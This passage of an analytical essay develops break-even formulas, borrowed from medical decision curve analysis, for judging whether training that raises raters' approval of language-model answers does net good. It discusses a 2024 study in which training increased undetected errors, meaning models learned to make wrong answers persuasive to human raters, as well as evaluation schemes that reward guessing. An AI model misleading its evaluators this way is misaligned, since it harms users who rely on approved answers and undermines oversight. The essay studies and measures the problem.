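In the example, the net gain is 14 − 3k per 100 questions, which is zero at the break-even value of k = 14/3, or about 4.7. People who rely on approved answers gain from the training if an undetected error does less harm than about 4.7 correct answers do good, and lose if it does more.

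For trivia, k is small. If a quiz player loses nothing for a wrong answer, k is 0 and the net gain is 14 points. If the player loses a point for each mistake, k is 1 and the net gain is 11. For medical dosage, k is much larger, because a correct answer may save a nurse a minute with a reference book, while a wrong one that looks right could put a patient in intensive care. If k is 100, the net change is −286.

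Even when training produces a positive net change, users may still be better off ignoring the model. After training, the approved answers are worth 54 − 18k, which is positive only if k is below 3. If k is 4, training reduces the user's loss from 20 to 18, but ignoring the model would reduce it to zero. The break-even of 4.7 therefore matters to people who will use the model either way, such as staff whose employer has built it into their software. Anyone who can stop using the model is better off doing so if k is above 3.

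If k is below about 0.27, accepting every answer from the after model is worth more than checking. Accepting everything gives 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, worth 60 − 40k, compared with 54 − 18k from checking.

### Rejected correct answers and time spent checking

A rejected correct answer already costs something under this scheme, because it fails to earn the 1 that approval would bring. An extra charge makes sense only if the rejection leaves the reader worse off than no answer at all. A programmer might have the right approach in mind, misjudge a working program that uses it, and then abandon the approach. If each such rejection costs an extra r, the net change becomes

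net change = Δa − kΔb − rΔc

In the example, correct-rejected answers fall by 4 per 100, which adds 4r to the gain from training. If r is 1, the break-even penalty for an undetected error rises from 4.7 to 6. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) make a similar extension in medical statistics. Their paper, *Decision curve analysis revisited*, separates the net benefit for treated patients from that for untreated patients and defines an overall net benefit that covers both.

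Checking time can matter more. Suppose a correct answer saves ten minutes and checking any answer takes three. Checking 100 answers then takes as much time as 30 correct answers save. If answers from both models take equally long to check, this doesn't affect the comparison between them. But if the after model writes longer answers that take four minutes to check, checking 100 of them takes as much time as 40 correct answers save, and the break-even value of k falls to 1.3. Using the after model at all would then be worthwhile only if k were below about 0.8.

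When it is hard to put a value on the time spent checking, a method from medicine may help. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest asking how many patients one would put through a perfect test to find a single case. They call the reciprocal of that number the "test harm" and subtract it from the benefit. Similarly, a reader who would check at most five answers to obtain one that was certainly correct should subtract 0.2 per check.

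### Break-even costs in the 2024 study

If correctness did not change, the totals published by Wen and colleagues imply that training with the general reward added 1.0 approved correct answers and 8.4 undetected errors per 100 questions. Training was then worthwhile only if believing a wrong answer did less than about 0.12 times as much harm as a correct answer did good, which would be true for few uses. With the 1.8-point fall in correctness that they report for this setup, the threshold drops to about 0.01.

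In the other two setups, no positive k makes training worthwhile, because undetected errors rose while correct-approved answers fell or barely changed. Even a user unharmed by errors would have gained nothing. The programming result is close enough to zero that a small gain in correctness would change it, but a 5-point gain would raise the break-even k to only 0.2. With the task-specific reward, correctness would have had to rise by 9.6 points before the break-even k became positive.

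These figures apply to three particular training runs, and the critics in ICLR Blogposts give good reasons to think that faults in the setup made the results worse.

### From a cost to a confidence threshold

The same k determines how sure a reader should be before accepting an answer. If the chance that it is correct is q, accepting it is worth q − k(1 − q) on average. This is positive when

q > k / (1 + k)

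A k of 1 requires more than 50% confidence, a k of 3 requires 75%, and a k of 9 requires 90%. In the running example, 75% of approved answers are correct after training, so relying on them stops being worthwhile at a k of 3. Training adds 17 approved answers, of which 14 (82%) are correct, corresponding to the break-even k of 4.7.

Some exams use this rule to discourage guessing, and earlier versions of the SAT, the American college entrance test, also penalised wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can never lower a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, and deducting threshold / (1 − threshold) points for each wrong answer.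 This penalty is k, which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently by mistake, since its formula gives 3.

An experiment in the later version of the paper shows how the exam rule, which governs whether a model answers, connects to the break-even analysis, which concerns answers that a rater has approved. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and, if the two answers disagreed, say they did not know. This made every model less accurate, because it discarded some correct answers along with the errors. Assuming that a reader accepts every answer given, the published scores are enough to calculate how harmful an error must be, relative to the benefit of a correct answer, for the change to be worthwhile.

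| Model | Correct answers lost per 100 | Wrong answers avoided per 100 | Change pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, k is 0 and the change would lower all four models' scores. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct one does good, though the result for Gemini is close. Kalai and colleagues also told the models the penalty in advance. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so a model that always declined to answer would have scored higher.

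### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors face a similar trade-off when a test finds some cancers and also sends healthy people for biopsies. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for judging such tests in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis*. They start from the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because it reveals how the patient weighs the two possible mistakes. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not below that, treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a test is

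net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

where n is the number of patients. This has the same form as a − kb. In medicine the weight is usually below 1, because an unnecessary biopsy does less harm than a missed cancer. For a rater, the false positive is a wrong answer that somebody goes on to use, so the weight is often above 1.

The 2019 guide compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The importer needs an exchange rate to subtract costs from income, and k is the exchange rate between errors and correct answers. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a similar formula in 1884, with a profit for each true positive and a loss for each false one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, notes that this profit and loss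 are usually unknown and impossible to measure.

Net benefit also makes it easy to compare a test with treating everyone or no one. In the guide's invented example, 10% of men with a suspicious blood result have high-grade prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. With a 10% threshold, the test has a net benefit of 3 per 100 men, and a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of 0. With a 5% threshold, the figures are 3.5 and 5.3, so a man who is very worried about cancer should have the biopsy without the test. He is like the quiz player who accepts every answer without checking.

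When doctors use a risk model, the threshold also determines which patients count as positive, so the numbers of true and false positives change with it. A study of raters normally has only one pair of values for a and b, which reflect whatever standard the raters applied. People checking doses would approve fewer answers than people checking trivia. If raters state their confidence, researchers can recalculate a and b at the threshold that matches each k. Otherwise the analysis will exaggerate the harm at high k, because it treats people with a great deal to lose as no more careful than anyone else.

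### Errors that cost more on some questions

One k for a whole test can give the wrong answer even if it is a fair average. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Suppose that 90 of every 100 questions are routine, with a k of 1, and the other 10 are serious, with a k of 20. The average k is 2.9, which would make training in the running example worth 5.3 points. But suppose that routine questions account for 13 of the 14 extra correct answers and 1 of the 3 extra errors. The other correct answer and the other 2 errors are on serious questions. The true net change is then

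(13 − 1 × 1) + (1 − 20 × 2) = −27

The average was wrong because it weighted the harm from errors by how common each kind of question is. Weighting by each kind's share of the extra errors gives a k of 13.7 and the correct total. This weighting can also make training look better, if the new errors are mostly on questions where little is at stake.

To correct for this, a study should sort questions by stakes before looking at the results, calculate the net change for each group with its own k, and add up the net changes. High-stakes questions are often rare, so the study may have to over-sample them to measure their errors. It should also allow for correct answers being worth more when the stakes are high.

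### More use of a better model

A study compares the models on the same number of questions, but people may use a better model more. The total number of undetected errors can then rise even if the number per question falls. In the earlier scenario based on the critics' repaired experiment, undetected errors fell from about 24 to about 20 per 100 questions. If people asked a quarter more questions, the total would be slightly higher than before training.

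Greater use also brings more correct answers, so a rise in total errors does not by itself show that the training was harmful. In the running example, suppose users ask 1,000 questions before training and 1,500 after. Correct-approved answers rise from 400 to 810 and undetected errors from 150 to 270. The break-even value of k is 410/120, or 3.4, down from 4.7 with constant use. As use grows further, it approaches 3, the value at which relying on the model after training stops being worthwhile. Extra use therefore helps people whose k is below 3 and harms those whose k is above 3.

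That calculation assumes that the additional questions would otherwise have gone unanswered. If people used to take them to a search engine or a colleague, the model's answers should be compared with the correct and wrong answers they would have got there. Total errors matter most when they harm somebody other than the user. For example, a programmer may accept a few more bugs in exchange for faster work, but those bugs can leak the data of customers who did not agree to the risk.

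### Raters who are not the eventual users

Raters and users may have different reasons to be careful. Wen and colleagues paid their question-answering raters $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one each cost a rater $1.50, so it made sense to approve any answer more than 50% likely to be correct. That threshold suits a user with a k of 1. The study did not compare raters of different ability.

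In the running example, training is better for less careful people than for more careful ones. Users who accept everything get 10 more correct answers and 10 fewer wrong ones per 100 after training, so they gain at any k. Because they accept every answer, only correctness matters for them, and the raters' higher false positive rate makes no difference.

Researchers can reduce the mismatch by recruiting raters who resemble the users and giving them similar incentives. For a k of 9, they could give each rater a starting balance, add a small bonus for each correct answer approved, and deduct nine times as much for each wrong answer approved, with no payment for rejections. Users would still differ in how much time and expertise they have, so repeating the calculation for a stricter and a more lenient group would help.

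### Plotting the net change

Since people disagree about k, a study should show the net change over a range of k values. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends the same for medical tests, because the exchange rate is subjective. For a given Δa and Δb, the net change plotted against k is a straight line that starts at Δa, falls by Δb for each unit of k, and crosses zero at the break-even value of k.

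The line also needs an uncertainty band. The next table gives approximate values for the running example, based on the 200 questions in the earlier transition table. These values include only the chance variation from the choice of questions.

| k | Net change per 100 questions | 95% interval | Chance that training pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14 | 6 to 22 | over 99% |
| 1 | +11 | −1 to 23 | 97% |
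| 3 | +5 | −18 to 28 | 66% |
| 9 | −13 | −73 to 47 | 34% |

The band widens because k multiplies the uncertainty about undetected errors. The estimated 3-point rise in these errors has a 95% interval from about −3 to 9 points, so they may have fallen. If they did, training would be a net benefit at any k, so these data put no upper limit on the break-even k. Reporting only the estimate of 4.7 would leave this out.

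The band should describe the difference between the two models. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* that overlap between a band around one model's curve and another curve can mislead, because curves calculated from the same patients tend to rise and fall together. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, a study of Parkinson's disease, plots a band around one of its six prediction models and urges caution because that band overlaps the other curves.

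They also argue against waiting for statistical significance. A traveller who must catch a train should take a bus that arrives on time in 70% of cases over one that does so in 67%, even if the difference could be due to chance. Uncertainty is a reason to collect more data, but in the meantime people should choose the option with the better estimate. This is persuasive for a doctor with a patient waiting, but a developer can often delay a release. A delay to collect a few hundred more judgements may be a small drawback compared with the errors it could prevent.

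Researchers should fix the range of k before seeing the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but interprets only those from 5% to 30%, a range chosen in advance. For a trivia app, a developer might choose values of k from 0 to 1, and the running example would favour training at every value. For a dosage tool, the range might be 20 to 200. The estimate would then be negative at every value, but with only 200 questions there would still be about a one-in-five chance that training has a net benefit.
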